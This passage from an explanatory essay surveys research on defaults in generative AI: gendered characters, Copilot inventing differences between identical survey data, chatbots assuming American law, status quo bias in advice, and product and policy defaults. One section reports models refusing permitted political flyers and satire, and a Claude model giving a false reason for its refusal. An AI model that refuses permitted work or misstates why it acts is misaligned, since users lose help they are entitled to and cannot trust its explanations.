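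"Her partner" made the stories still more uniform. Rios-Sialer's measure of how far a typical story departs from the average fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Part of this drop comes from the design, because three of the four scores already hardly varied. Most of the measured variation lay in whether the judges read the nurse as a woman, which the word "her" settles. The comparison with "his" is more informative, because "her" barely changed the stories in other respects, whereas "his" changed the couple as well as the nurse. With "his", same-sex couples went from 1% to 20%, though neither opening states the partner's sex.

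The near-total absence of male nurses and same-sex couples is unrealistic, although a female default here could seem realistic because most real nurses are women. The experiment covers one request to one small model from 2024, so it is limited evidence about current systems.

Workforce statistics can't justify a default gender for animals in stories. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh had six models continue a line in which an animal says it must go somewhere. They varied the animal and the destination, then identified the pronouns that referred to the animal. Of the 23,800 stories, 40.6% used masculine pronouns, 2.2% used feminine ones, 38.2% used neutral ones (nearly always "it"), and 19% used none. Journalists at *The Pudding* had earlier given 1,327 readers almost the same task, always with a river as the destination.

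| Writer | Feminine | Masculine | Neutral or unstated |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 3.2% | 11.5% | 85.3% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.2% | 27.9% | 71.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8% | 34.3% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o | 2.8% | 40.2% | 57.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7% | 62.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.8% | 65.2% | 33.0% |
| All six models | 2.2% | 40.6% | 57.2% |
| All six models, river only | 2.8% | 31.6% | 65.6% |
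| Human readers, river only | 13.4% | 39.8% | 46.7% |

When an animal had a gender, the models made it masculine 95% of the time, compared with 75% for the human writers. Dogs were feminine in 19 of 3,400 stories and bears in 8. More than half of the feminine animals were cats.

Finkley and colleagues argue that neutrality does damage by hiding a masculine default and crowding out feminine characters. The figures support only part of this. In the matched river stories, the models wrote about a fifth fewer masculine animals than people did, but almost four-fifths fewer feminine ones, so the extra neutral characters disproportionately replaced feminine ones. Across the six models, though, more neutrality didn't go with fewer feminine animals. OLMo 3 was the most neutral and had the second-highest feminine share, while GPT-5.1 was the least neutral and had one of the lowest. From one model to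 the next, neutral characters mostly replaced masculine ones. The table therefore gives no reason to expect that GPT-5.1 would write even fewer feminine animals if it wrote more neutrally.

The researchers suspect that developers trained the models to use neutral wording as a safeguard, but they could not check this. Their human writers were volunteers from one publication's audience and may differ from the people who write children's books.

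### Erasure and expectations

Critics claim that these defaults cause two main harms. One is erasure, where a group largely disappears from what a system produces. The other is that repeated defaults reinforce what people expect of each other.

Whether a model erases a group depends partly on how often the group appears in its output, and on the reference used for comparison. Ghosh and Caliskan found that Stable Diffusion's "person from Oceania" resembled its Australians (similarity 0.77) and New Zealanders (0.74) far more than its Papua New Guineans (0.31). They call this the erasure of Indigenous people, whom they describe as the majority in Oceania. But Australia alone has more than half of the region's population, and few Australians are Indigenous, so population shares would predict a lean towards Australians. The criticism is still fair if Papua New Guineans, roughly a fifth of the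 region's people, almost never appear.

When models rarely depict a group, the way they depict it can also do harm. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024) found that open-ended stories by language models largely left out Indigenous, Pacific Islander, queer and non-binary characters. The few stories it found containing the word "transgender" were all about someone who became homeless after coming out.

Whether such absences hurt anyone is harder to establish. *Neutrality Bites* argues that visibility gives a group public recognition and lets other readers empathise with it. This is plausible, but the study didn't measure effects on readers. Bailey and colleagues likewise infer that children absorb the link between "people" and "men" from the language around them. They cite evidence that children are sensitive to statistical patterns in language but didn't test whether children learn this one.

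The claim about expectations has better support, mostly from research on web images. *Representativeness and face-ism* cites a 2015 experiment in which image search results shifted people's estimates of the gender mix in occupations by about 7%. *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) found that gender bias is stronger in online images than in text, and that images influence viewers' beliefs more strongly. These results should carry over to generated pictures of nurses and engineers, since viewers may not know which pictures are generated. It's less obvious that they carry over to pictures of "a person" or of a bear at a river.

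The most direct evidence about generated faces concerns beauty, another detail that prompts usually leave open. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) tested 27 generators with prompts that never mentioned looks. Twenty-three generators had enough rated images for comparison with photographs of real people, and human raters found the faces from all 23 more attractive than the real ones, by 0.34 to 2.06 points on a seven-point scale. Automated measures of attractiveness gave the lowest scores to faces from prompts for Nigerian, Ethiopian and Black people. Those measures could favour white faces, so the researchers also applied them to photographs. On one measure, the gap between white and Black people was 0.61 standard deviations among generated faces but 0.23 among real ones.

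The researchers then had 570 Americans assess applicants for a customer service job. Some participants saw applications with AI-generated faces, others saw retouched or unaltered photographs, and everyone then judged the same real candidates. Those who had seen the AI faces rated the real candidates as less hireable and less trustworthy, and would have interviewed fewer of them. Retouched photographs had no such effect. This is good evidence that generated faces can change how people treat real applicants. However, the researchers had picked AI faces that raters found especially attractive, so a generator's ordinary output might have a weaker effect. The experiment also does not show how repeatedly seeing white faces or male engineers would affect people.

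### The case for local shares

Zheng and colleagues give a principled defence of defaults that match the local population. An invented chief executive has no true gender, so no single character's gender is an error. Over many stories, however, a system distributes chances to appear in a role. They argue that if the prompt names a country, the people whose representation counts are those who live there. Without a reason to favour some of them, each should count equally, so the characters should match population shares. For chief executives in the United States, the target would be 49.8% women.

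Zheng and colleagues reject the workforce figure of 33.0% as a general target because it reflects any barriers and discrimination that affected who got the job, and a story about a chief executive doesn't need to reproduce those. The figure would be the right target for a simulation of the current workforce, where the purpose is accuracy. They present their approach as a framework with stated premises, and someone who thinks fiction should resemble working life can reject the premise about residents.

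As with the family homes, the choice of target can change an audit's results considerably. Zheng and colleagues collected 51,840 texts about six roles in 12 places and measured their distance from population shares, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. The six models scored between 0.51 and 0.61. Replacing population shares with equal shares changed individual results by an average of 0.28 to 0.36. The choice hardly matters when a model makes every chief executive a woman, because that doesn't match the workforce, the population or equal shares. A set of imagined people that is 96% white would be about right for some countries, but no country's population is 93.7% women.

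A generator that matches local population shares can't draw the same kind of person every time. Current generators don't match those shares even when the prompt names the place. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) compared pictures for American places, surnames and jobs with census figures. The closest generator had an average total variation distance of 0.31, meaning that nearly a third of its pictures, on average, would have had to change to match the census. Imagen 4 Fast drew too few Black people for every prompt where their census share was above 5%, including "A person from Baltimore".

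Even if a system's pictures matched a country's population exactly, a group that makes up 1% of the country would appear in one picture in a hundred, and most users would never see it. A request for "a person" also doesn't specify a place, so the system would have to guess where the user lives before it could match the local population.

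## The country, language and habits a model assumes of its user

A written answer also depends on guesses about the person asking. A recipe in cups and degrees Fahrenheit assumes an American kitchen, and advice on buying a car assumes a budget and somewhere to refuel or charge. A specific answer to a question about unemployment insurance depends on which country's scheme it concerns. A British cook will notice the Fahrenheit, but a worker who has just lost a job may not realize that the rules in an answer are another country's.

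Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, cite reports of AI systems applying the wrong country's rules. During the 2026 tax season, accountants in Canada had to correct AI guidance that applied American tax rules to Canadian taxpayers. A guide to British employment disputes warns that chatbots apply law from the wrong country and miss tribunal deadlines. These reports are anecdotes, so they can't show how often such errors happen.

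### Whose rules?

An experiment tested the free version of ChatGPT for the same problem from a Canadian user's point of view. It used 72 prompts that named no country, each entered five times, for a total of 360 answers. On institutional questions, ChatGPT frequently described American laws, agencies and procedures without saying that they were American. On questions about values, it consistently stressed the community and the public good, which Canadians would find familiar. According to the study, this combination makes users more trusting and the foreign rules harder to notice. That is plausible, but the experiment collected only ChatGPT's answers, so it couldn't measure trust. ChatGPT may also stress the public good to everybody, in which case its answers about values weren't particularly Canadian.

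Wang and Suresh ran a larger test in two languages. They wrote 60 short prompts, such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms", with no country, agency or statute specified, and prepared each one in English and Mandarin Chinese. They gave these to four models from American developers and three from Chinese developers, under three sets of instructions. A bilingual annotator recorded which country's system each of the 2,520 answers described. The table combines the results for all seven models and covers two of the three sets of instructions.

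| Added instruction | Prompt language | United States | China | Another country or region | Several compared | None in particular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | English | 23.6% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 46.2% | 25.5% |
| None | Chinese | 1.0% | 51.0% | 0.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| Give only one answer | English | 74.5% | 0.7% | 16.0% | 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Give only one answer | Chinese | 2.4% | 53.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 42.9% |

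In Chinese, the models described China's rules about half the time under either condition. In English, they usually compared countries or kept to general principles, but the instruction to give one answer tripled the share of answers that described American rules. A milder instruction to answer "directly and concisely" left that share at about 25%. An audit that used only the milder instruction would therefore have found a fairly weak American default, even though the United States was by far the most common choice when the models had to give one answer.

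Which country's rules the models described depended much more on the language of the prompt than on the developer's home country. When allowed only one answer, the Chinese models described American rules in 81% of their answers to English prompts, compared with 70% for the American models. Across all three conditions, the American models described American rules in fewer than 1% of their answers to Chinese prompts.

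Wang and Suresh acknowledge that the two sets of prompts differ in more than language. The Chinese versions use simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China and Singapore but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong. At least one also uses the official mainland term for administrative reconsideration, *xingzheng fuyi*. A model that answers with mainland rules may be responding to these clues as well as to the language. Prompts in traditional characters would help separate the effect of the script from that of the language. The prompts also read like encyclopedia headings, whereas a real user would probably describe a situation and might mention a currency or a city.

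The language of a question can be a reasonable clue to the user's country. If most people who ask about labour law in Chinese live in mainland China, always answering with mainland rules gives the best average result, as the "always A" rule does. But it gives the wrong law to users living elsewhere, mostly migrants, students and members of long-settled communities abroad, every time they ask in the language they know best.

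Mainland users may not be the majority of people who write to some chatbots in Chinese. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't officially offer their chatbots in mainland China, so people who write to those chatbots in Chinese are more likely than Chinese speakers in general to live under another country's laws. Each country's share of the Chinese training text is therefore a poor estimate of its share of these users. A chatbot can avoid relying on either share by asking which country the user means or by naming the country at the start of its answer.

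### Values and dialects

Earlier research found a similar lean in opinions. According to Wang and Suresh's summary, Durmus and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models' default answers were closest to public opinion in the United States and parts of Western Europe. Tao and colleagues found a similar pattern that year using the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about subjects such as religion, family and politics. In 2025, Haslett and colleagues reported that American values persist even in models built in China. A model can therefore lean towards American values and still describe Chinese institutions to anyone who writes in Chinese.

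The language of a question can also change a political answer. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes a study that American university researchers published in *Nature* in May 2026. When they asked ChatGPT in English whether China is a democracy, it said China isn't generally considered one. When they asked in Chinese, it said that depends on how one defines democracy. The researchers attribute such differences to government-influenced training text in other languages, though they found no evidence that any government had tried to change what chatbots produce. This example doesn't show how large the effect is.

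Within English, the default is the standard dialect, which models handle best. Most of the research compares Standard American English with African American Vernacular English (AAVE). *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) reviews studies in which models performed worse or showed a consistent bias with AAVE, on tasks that included detecting hate speech and solving logical and mathematical problems. In one experiment, models chose harsher sentences for defendants whose tweets were in AAVE. Another study found no significant difference between the dialects when models recommended universities or places to live.

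If a model solves maths problems less reliably when they are written in a nonstandard dialect, speakers of that dialect have to switch to the standard one to get equally reliable answers. The standard dialect is then the model's default, even though its answers never mention dialect. Kearney and colleagues caution that earlier researchers often put dialect into their prompts in unnatural ways, so the size of the difference in ordinary conversations is uncertain.

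### Guessing who is asking

A model could try to work out who is asking instead of assuming a standard user, but it may guess wrongly or use the guess where it is irrelevant to the answer. *DAIQ* (Panda, Patel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would correctly decline to guess a person's identity from questions that reveal almost nothing about it, such as "What should I know before going on a cruise?" The researchers gave 212 of these questions to 18 models and asked each model to infer the writer's gender, race, wealth, education and urban or rural location.

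GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 guessed the writer's traits almost every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. Some models guessed certain traits much more often than others. Qwen2.5-72B seldom guessed race or gender but inferred the writer's education for more than 95% of the questions. The imagined writer was usually a man, and almost always white, urban and well educated. When models guessed that the writer was a woman, they often cited care work, empathy or household planning.

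A model's guess about race also partly reflects an assumption about where the user lives. Panda and colleagues offered only "Black" and "White" as categories, and a model that chooses "White" will usually be right about users in the United States and wrong about users in Nigeria. The choice of categories also partly reflects an assumption about country.

DAIQ measures how readily a model guesses when a prompt asks it to, so it is weaker evidence about ordinary use. A chatbot that just answers the question about cruises may infer nothing about the writer. Panda and colleagues also compared ordinary answers with answers written for the inferred groups, and report that such inferences can shape a response. Telling the models to abstain substantially reduced the guessing without retraining. GPT-5's results suggest developers can also build this restraint into a model.

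Kearney and colleagues tested two models, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, using 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots. They added one new question to the end of each conversation and compared the models' answers across groups of users. The questions asked for a yes or no or for a salary figure, and the correct answer didn't depend on who was asking. One set, for example, gave all the facts needed to decide whether the user qualified for an American government benefit.

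Llama 3's answers to Black and white users differed significantly on just under half of the medical questions. At the researchers' threshold, chance alone would produce a significant difference on about 5% of them. Across all the medical questions, Black users were more likely to be advised to seek care. The models also suggested lower salaries for non-white applicants than for white ones, and higher salaries for women than for men.

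The average differences were small, however. In the researchers' charts for gender and ethnicity, they were at most about 500 dollars for salary answers and about 0.1 in log odds (the logarithm of the odds of a "yes") for yes-or-no answers. A change of 0.1 would move a 50% chance of a "yes" to 52.5%. Shifts this small are detectable across thousands of conversations. For the medical and legal sets, the researchers also kept the questions on which each model was least certain, where a slight influence is most likely to change the answer.

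The paper's title attributes these changes to the way people talk, but the conversations also differed in subject. If older people talked more about religion and younger people more about computing, a model could have reacted to the topics without inferring anybody's age. Rewriting the same conversation in different styles would isolate the effect of style, but it would introduce the artificiality that Kearney and colleagues wanted to avoid. Whether style or subject causes the changes, a user who asks if a symptom needs a doctor may get an answer that depends partly on an unrelated earlier conversation.

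Whether a fixed default or a guess about the user is riskier depends on the question. Unemployment insurance rules differ by country, so a model has to find out the user's country, guess it, or cover several possibilities. But once an applicant for a benefit has supplied all the relevant facts, their ethnicity doesn't affect the correct answer, so even an accurate guess about it can only do harm. Medical questions are harder to classify because age and sex affect some diagnoses. Kearney and colleagues had a doctor check that neither affected the diagnosis for the symptoms they used.

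### Plans already in place

Advice can also assume that the user should carry on as before. In psychology, status quo bias means demanding stronger reasons for changing something than for keeping it. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo looked for this bias in climate-related advice from 11 language models. They wrote 7,548 queries about cars, recipes, home heating and policy, and gave each one to at least six of the models, a total of 54,888 prompts.

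The policy questions were the most tightly controlled part of ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026). In one example, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should have to pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advises against it. If the pause is already policy and the staffer asks about repealing it, the same chatbot advises keeping it. The researchers wrote 24 such scenarios, set the trade-off at every whole percentage from 1 to 100, and presented each plan both as a new proposal and as existing policy. Six models answered all 4,800 versions.

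The models recommended going ahead with about 70% of the existing plans and 34% of the new ones. Differences between the models accounted for only 6.2% of the variation in the answers, so the tendency wasn't limited to one company's product. Two newer models from 2026 behaved similarly. ScholarPeer also reports that the odds of a recommendation to go ahead were on average 7.5 times as high for existing plans. The two percentages alone give an odds ratio of about 4.5 (0.70/0.30 divided by 0.34/0.66). The higher figure probably comes from a statistical analysis that allows for differences between scenarios.

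A preference for existing policy is only one possible explanation. In the turbine example, the chatbot in effect answers "no" both to introducing the pause and to ending it. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes experiments in which language models favoured inaction more strongly than people did and, unlike people, also leaned towards answering "no". Either habit would produce the same answers about the turbines. Or the models may be deferring to decisions their users have already made. Questions in which "yes" means keeping the policy would help to separate these explanations.

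Some preference for existing plans may be justified. Changing a policy has drawbacks that a short prompt leaves out, and a plan already in operation is at least known to be feasible. It is hard to say how large a gap those reasons would support, but 36 percentage points is a lot when the stated trade-off is identical. The preference can also favour either side of the trade-off. Keeping the turbine pause protects birds but harms the climate, while refusing to introduce one does the opposite. The researchers worry that a general habit of keeping existing arrangements will usually favour the more polluting option, because most of those arrangements have high emissions.

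The pattern was weaker or missing in everyday advice. The researchers found no strong sign of status quo bias in recipes or heating advice. About 40% of the suggested recipes were vegetarian or vegan, and 21% of the heating recommendations were for heat pumps. The models were 4.1 times as likely to suggest an electric vehicle to users whose old car was electric, though the researchers call this result tentative. These users probably already have somewhere to charge a car, so part of the difference could be good advice.

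According to the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), the chatbots recommended electric cars more often to users who said they were from Norway, where such cars dominate new sales, than to users who said they were from Canada. In both countries, they recommended electric cars less often than people were buying them. Old training text might explain this gap, since a model trained on several years of writing about cars would have learned from many articles written when electric cars were rarer. If so, its defaults are partly out of date.

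### Restrictions from somewhere else

A country's name can also affect whether a model helps at all. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from six companies in March 2026 for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). It chose five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The models refused 34% of requests for a protest flyer or a satirical limerick about the first group and 14% of those about the second.

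The gap didn't extend to every political request. Models declined to give a yes-or-no opinion of a government or leader 41% of the time for both groups. They refused more than 90% of requests to justify or satirise violence, with little difference between the groups. When models did give an opinion, they were more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive countries, often citing the user's safety or the legal risk.

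Some refusals cited foreign law directly. One model, responding to a request from Australia, wrote that it couldn't produce content that "violates lèse-majesté laws", which make it a crime to insult the Thai monarchy. The Oversight Board worries that models are applying such restrictions in countries where they have no legal force. ABC News gives the example of a demonstrator in Brisbane who wants material about events in China or Saudi Arabia.

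The experiment didn't test that case. The flyer prompt began "There is a protest in" and the country's name, so anyone handing out the flyer about Thailand's king would be in Thailand and at real risk of prison. Models reached through a developer interface also normally can't see where a request comes from. Caution about the law is easier to defend here, though a model could have written the flyer and protected the user with a warning. The limerick prompt is a better test of an assumed norm because it mentions no protest and doesn't suggest that the user lives in the country. Models generally refused limericks less often than flyers, so the combined figures of 34% and 14% probably overstate how far models apply foreign speech laws to people elsewhere.

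Local law can't explain the whole pattern either. Taiwan protects political speech, but its refusal rate was the fifth highest of the ten places and higher than those of the other four permissive ones. The models' own explanations don't help much. A Claude model refused to make a flyer about Turkey's president, saying it makes none about "any political figure, regardless of country", but it made flyers about Donald Trump and King Charles every time. A user who asked only about Turkey would have had no reason to doubt the explanation. The Board found no sign that such a rule existed and couldn't determine whether the difference came from training data, safety training or a deliberate restriction.

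## Defaults set by product design and written policy

The Oversight Board couldn't tell whether the refusal to make a flyer about Turkey came from training or from a deliberate restriction. Other defaults are easier to trace because a company chose them. The company decides which model runs when someone opens the app, what instructions go before the user's message, and which voice reads the answer aloud. Users can change some of these settings, but people tend to keep an option that is already selected, which behavioural scientists call the default effect.

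The standard example is organ donation. In 2003, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein compared consent rates in 11 European countries. In the seven countries that counted adults as donors unless they opted out, about 98% of people stayed on as donors. In the four where people had to sign up, about 15% did (summarised in Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues, 2024, *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*). Johnson and Goldstein also ran an online experiment with 161 people. When participants had to opt in, 42% agreed to be donors, compared with 82% when they had to opt out and 79% when neither answer was preselected. Changing the answer took one click, so effort can't explain much of the gap.

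There are three usual explanations for why people keep default settings. One is low effort, because keeping a setting takes no work. Another is implied endorsement, where people assume that whoever chose the setting was recommending it. The third is a reference-point effect, where people treat the preselected option as something they already have, so losing it weighs more heavily than an equal gain from switching.

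In *When and why defaults influence decisions* (2019), Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues combined 58 sets of results from 73,675 people. Preselecting an option increased its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average, or about 27 percentage points for yes-or-no choices. The results varied widely. Preselection significantly increased uptake in 46 sets, had no significant effect in ten and significantly reduced uptake in two. Effects were larger in studies where the design suggested endorsement or made the option look like the status quo. The ease of opting out made no clear difference, but few of the studies made it hard. Chile, by contrast, made refusing organ donation harder by replacing a tick box with a notarised statement.

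Researchers have since disputed both the organ-donation example and the size of default effects. Dallacker and colleagues followed deceased donation in Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales before and after each switched to an opt-out system, and found no increase. Relatives may still refuse, and hospitals need surgeons and transplant coordinators. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), a review, is more favourable to opt-out systems but treats them as one factor among many. A 24-country study described by the University of Nottingham (2025) found that these systems may reduce donations from living people, leaving the total supply no larger.

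Researchers also disagree about how well nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented, work in general. A 2022 analysis of 447 results found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reduced this to 0.04 after allowing for unpublished negative results. The estimate for the group of nudges that includes defaults fell from 0.58 to 0.12. Its range, 0 to 0.43, is too wide to settle the question. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that the near-zero average depends on assuming that true effects are spread evenly around their mean. Even under that assumption, the effects in the expected direction average between 0.26 and 0.44. Preselection therefore clearly works in some settings, but an average is a poor guide to how well it will work in a new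 one.

None of this research measured generative AI products. Jachimowicz and colleagues finished their search for studies in May 2017, before today's chatbots existed. The studies they combined also gave people an option they could decline. A menu for choosing a model is similar, but a hidden system prompt isn't, because the user never sees a choice.

### Where a product fills the gaps

The table covers five design choices that affect what a user gets without asking for it.

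| Design choice | What the company supplies | What it can change | What the user can usually see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preselected model | A model, or a program that picks one for each request | How long the system works on a task and whether it runs code | The name of the setting, but not always which model answered |
| System prompt | Instructions placed before the user's message | Tone, format, permitted topics and assumptions about the user | Nothing, unless the company publishes it |
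| Prompt expansion | Extra description added to a short request for a picture | Any visual detail the user left open | The picture, and sometimes the longer prompt |
| Single answer | One output instead of several | Whether the user notices that other outputs were possible | The answer, but not the alternatives |
| Preset voice | A recorded or synthetic voice | The speaker's apparent gender, age and accent | The voice, with others in a menu |

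Companies can disclose some of this hidden text. Anthropic has published the system prompts of its Claude apps since 2024. OpenAI's DALL-E 3, released in 2023, expanded short requests automatically, and its developer interface returned the longer prompt with the picture. Users still have to read the text and work out which sentence caused a particular detail.

Showing users several answers reveals a default only if the answers differ. If a system follows the "always A" rule and plans museum visits for everyone, users learn no more from four itineraries than from one.

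A request for varied pictures can also change one feature and leave other defaults in place. BlueSky Thinking's *The ChatGPT Selfies That Capture The Myth Of Neutral Technology* gives one anecdote about asking ChatGPT for a selfie. ChatGPT drew a young woman in a bedroom, then offered other versions with people of different ages and backgrounds. Everyone in those versions wore a black T-shirt or a hoodie, and nobody smiled.

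### Two countries with the same answers

The model a product selects by default can determine whether an analysis is right. In *Real signals or artificial stereotypes?*, the mathematician Adam Kucharski describes a 2026 test of Microsoft Copilot. He generated 2,000 survey answers about emotions, labelled them "UK", and labelled an exact copy "US". He then shuffled the 4,000 answers together and asked Copilot how the two countries differed, using the "Auto" setting, which picks a model for the user. Copilot described differences in tone, intensity and wording, though the two sets of answers were identical.

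Kucharski next made five copies of 200 statements about career hopes and labelled each copy with a different country. Copilot again reported differences. When he asked for a closer look, it counted keywords and got identical totals for all five countries. But it then offered a more detailed breakdown, in which Italians were three times as likely as Britons to want a career in the arts and Americans were 1.5 times as focused on business as the French.

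The Decoder's *Why you shouldn't leave model selection on default in Copilot* repeated the career test with several products. Copilot on Auto and Google's Gemini Flash 3.5 answered with national stereotypes. ChatGPT's "Instant" setting and Claude Opus 4.7 automatically switched to longer reasoning, wrote code to examine the file and found the duplicates. Copilot and Gemini also found them, but only after the tester selected their reasoning models from a menu that many users never open.

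Reasoning alone may not explain the difference, since the models that succeeded could count exact copies with code. Kucharski says only that some reasoning models catch the problem, and warns that counting works less well on real surveys, where people express similar views in different words. He also mentions a report that Claude invented results when prompted to act as a statistics expert. All these tests involved too few runs to show how often each product fails.

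Stereotypes, too, are only part of the cause. In *Don't Trust LLMs with Open-Ended Text Analysis*, Frailey (2026) reran the test with the country names replaced, and models still reported differences. Kucharski had asked how the countries differed, which presupposes that they did. That question alone may have led models to invent a difference, with the country names determining what it was, such as a love of the arts for Italy.

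Kucharski worries that many people keep the default settings. He cites a report that about 97% of Copilot use involves the standard version he tested, rather than the more integrated one that companies can add. The figure doesn't show how many of those people leave the model on Auto. They may also have the standard version because their employer chose it, in which case the default may have influenced the employer rather than the user.

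### The instructions behind "a botanist"

Many newer image generators first pass the user's request through a language model. The model's system prompt includes an instruction to elaborate on details such as colour, composition and position. The language model then produces an encoding, which the generator uses to create the picture. Someone who types "A botanist" sees the picture but not the system prompt or the encoding.

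Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, compared four generators of this kind with four that use simpler text encoders. They wrote 1,024 prompts, made ten pictures from each and had an AI model label the gender, age, ethnicity and appearance of the people shown. Their bias score is 0 when the values of an unstated attribute appear equally often and 1 when the mix is as far from equal as possible. The generators with language models had higher scores on average, but they also differ from the others in size and training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the system prompt.

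A better test is to change only the system prompt, which Park, An and colleagues did with two of the generators.

| System prompt | Bias score, Qwen-Image | Bias score, SANA1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own | 0.902 | 0.876 |
| None | 0.890 | 0.867 |
| Written for each request to avoid stereotypes | 0.844 | 0.790 |

Deleting the system prompt lowered the scores by only about 1%, and SANA1.5's gender score even rose, from 0.906 to 0.916. Most of the skew must therefore come from elsewhere, probably from training. The encodings better support the paper's claim that system prompts strongly influence the process. Without the system prompt, job titles had weaker associations with gender, and fewer gendered words appeared when the researchers converted the encodings back into text.

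The wording of a system prompt can still matter more than its presence. Instructions tailored to each request reduced the scores more than deleting the system prompt did. But a fixed instruction to be fair raised the score for plain job titles, from 0.859 to 0.880 in Qwen-Image and from 0.857 to 0.872 in SANA1.5. A developer who adds such an instruction without measuring the result could strengthen the default.

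The study also tested prompt expansion by having a language model turn job titles into long descriptions. More detailed prompts generally produced pictures that matched the text better but had a stronger demographic skew. With Qwen-Image, pictures from the expanded prompts were also more alike, scoring 0.934 for similarity compared with 0.895 for plain job titles, on a scale where 1 means identical. Similarity barely changed with SANA1.5. The test generated ten pictures from each description, so a product that writes a new description every time might produce more variety.

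Adding a detail to a prompt can strengthen the defaults for details left unspecified, so a user who corrects one default may reinforce another. The prompt "a female civil engineer" often produced white women with blonde hair, although it specified neither race nor hair color.

### The voice that comes with the phone

UNESCO's *I'd Blush If I Could* (2019) criticised companies for giving voice assistants female voices by default, arguing that this associated women with obedient service. The title was Siri's reply to a sexist insult. The default voice also depended on the region. Siri originally had a female voice in American English and a male one in British English.

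In 2021, Apple stopped preselecting a voice for English-speaking users and asked them to choose one during device setup. Amazon added a masculine voice for Alexa the same year but kept the feminine one as the default. When OpenAI introduced spoken conversations in ChatGPT in 2023, it asked users to pick from five voices. Asking at setup works well for a voice because a person can judge one in a few seconds and makes the choice only once. Asking in advance about every detail that a future request might leave open would be much harder.

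### When nobody has given an instruction

Companies also set defaults in writing. OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, and it guides their training. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation.

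Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes an arrangement in which OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within both. A new subsection of the Model Spec covers how a model should use earlier conversations, stored memories and other context to infer what someone wants. OpenAI also added defaults on supporting human agency and following relevant social norms.

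Suppose someone asks a cooking app for a dinner idea. OpenAI's safety boundaries don't affect the choice of dish. The developer may have limited the app to meals that take under thirty minutes, and an earlier message may mention a nut allergy. None of this determines whether the meal contains meat, so the model has to fill that in. Social norms don't settle it either, because someone has to decide whose norms apply.

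The October version also dropped most of the style rules, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. An earlier version, which OpenAI introduced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, set a warm and empathetic conversational style and gave default guidance on formatting. Without a written rule, a model's default style depends more on its training and judgement, which outsiders can't inspect.

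This makes the Spec's examples more important, since they have to show what good judgement looks like. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new document similar in practice to the old one but criticises many of the new examples. In his view, their answers are obvious for several reasons at once, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Open requests are often difficult in this way because several answers would be acceptable.

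Anthropic's constitution plays a similar role for Claude. The new version, published in January 2026, distinguishes between Anthropic, operators (the businesses that build products on Claude) and users. Operators can adjust Claude's default behaviour within Anthropic's limits and can allow users to adjust it too. If an operator's instructions don't cover a request, Claude should try to help in a way that fits their spirit. If there is no system prompt, Claude should assume that someone is probably reaching it through the developer interface. On contested political questions, the default is to give balanced information and generally not to volunteer an opinion.

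### What a policy leaves out

Some animal advocates argue that leaving animals out of these documents favours existing habits just as a written preference would. If a policy doesn't mention animals, a model asked for dinner ideas without further instructions will tend to suggest what people commonly eat, which often means meat. OpenAI has accepted a version of this argument. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*, an earlier Spec stated that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda."

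The argument shows that leaving out a concern can favour one side, but not which concerns a company should add. The Spec could also mention the cost of food, religious dietary rules or the income of local farmers, and leaving out any of these also favours somebody. A model that steered everyone towards vegan meals would take a side too, and would often depart from what the user wanted. Animal advocates therefore need a further argument that the harm to animals is serious enough to outweigh this, and many make one.

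Including a concern in a written policy also doesn't determine what the model will do. Anthropic's 2026 constitution lists the welfare of non-human beings among many considerations for Claude to weigh, but it doesn't assign weights to these considerations or specify what kind of meal to suggest by default. The existing default is also mixed, since the chatbots in the Waterloo study often suggested vegetarian or vegan recipes.

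Operators and users can change the defaults, which is one defense of the current approach. This freedom is more useful to a vegetarian, who can ask for what they want in a word, than to someone who has no firm view and accepts the first suggestion. However, Jachimowicz and colleagues found signs that preselection affects environmental choices less than other choices. Operators can change a default for everyone who uses their product, but their customers may never learn of the change.

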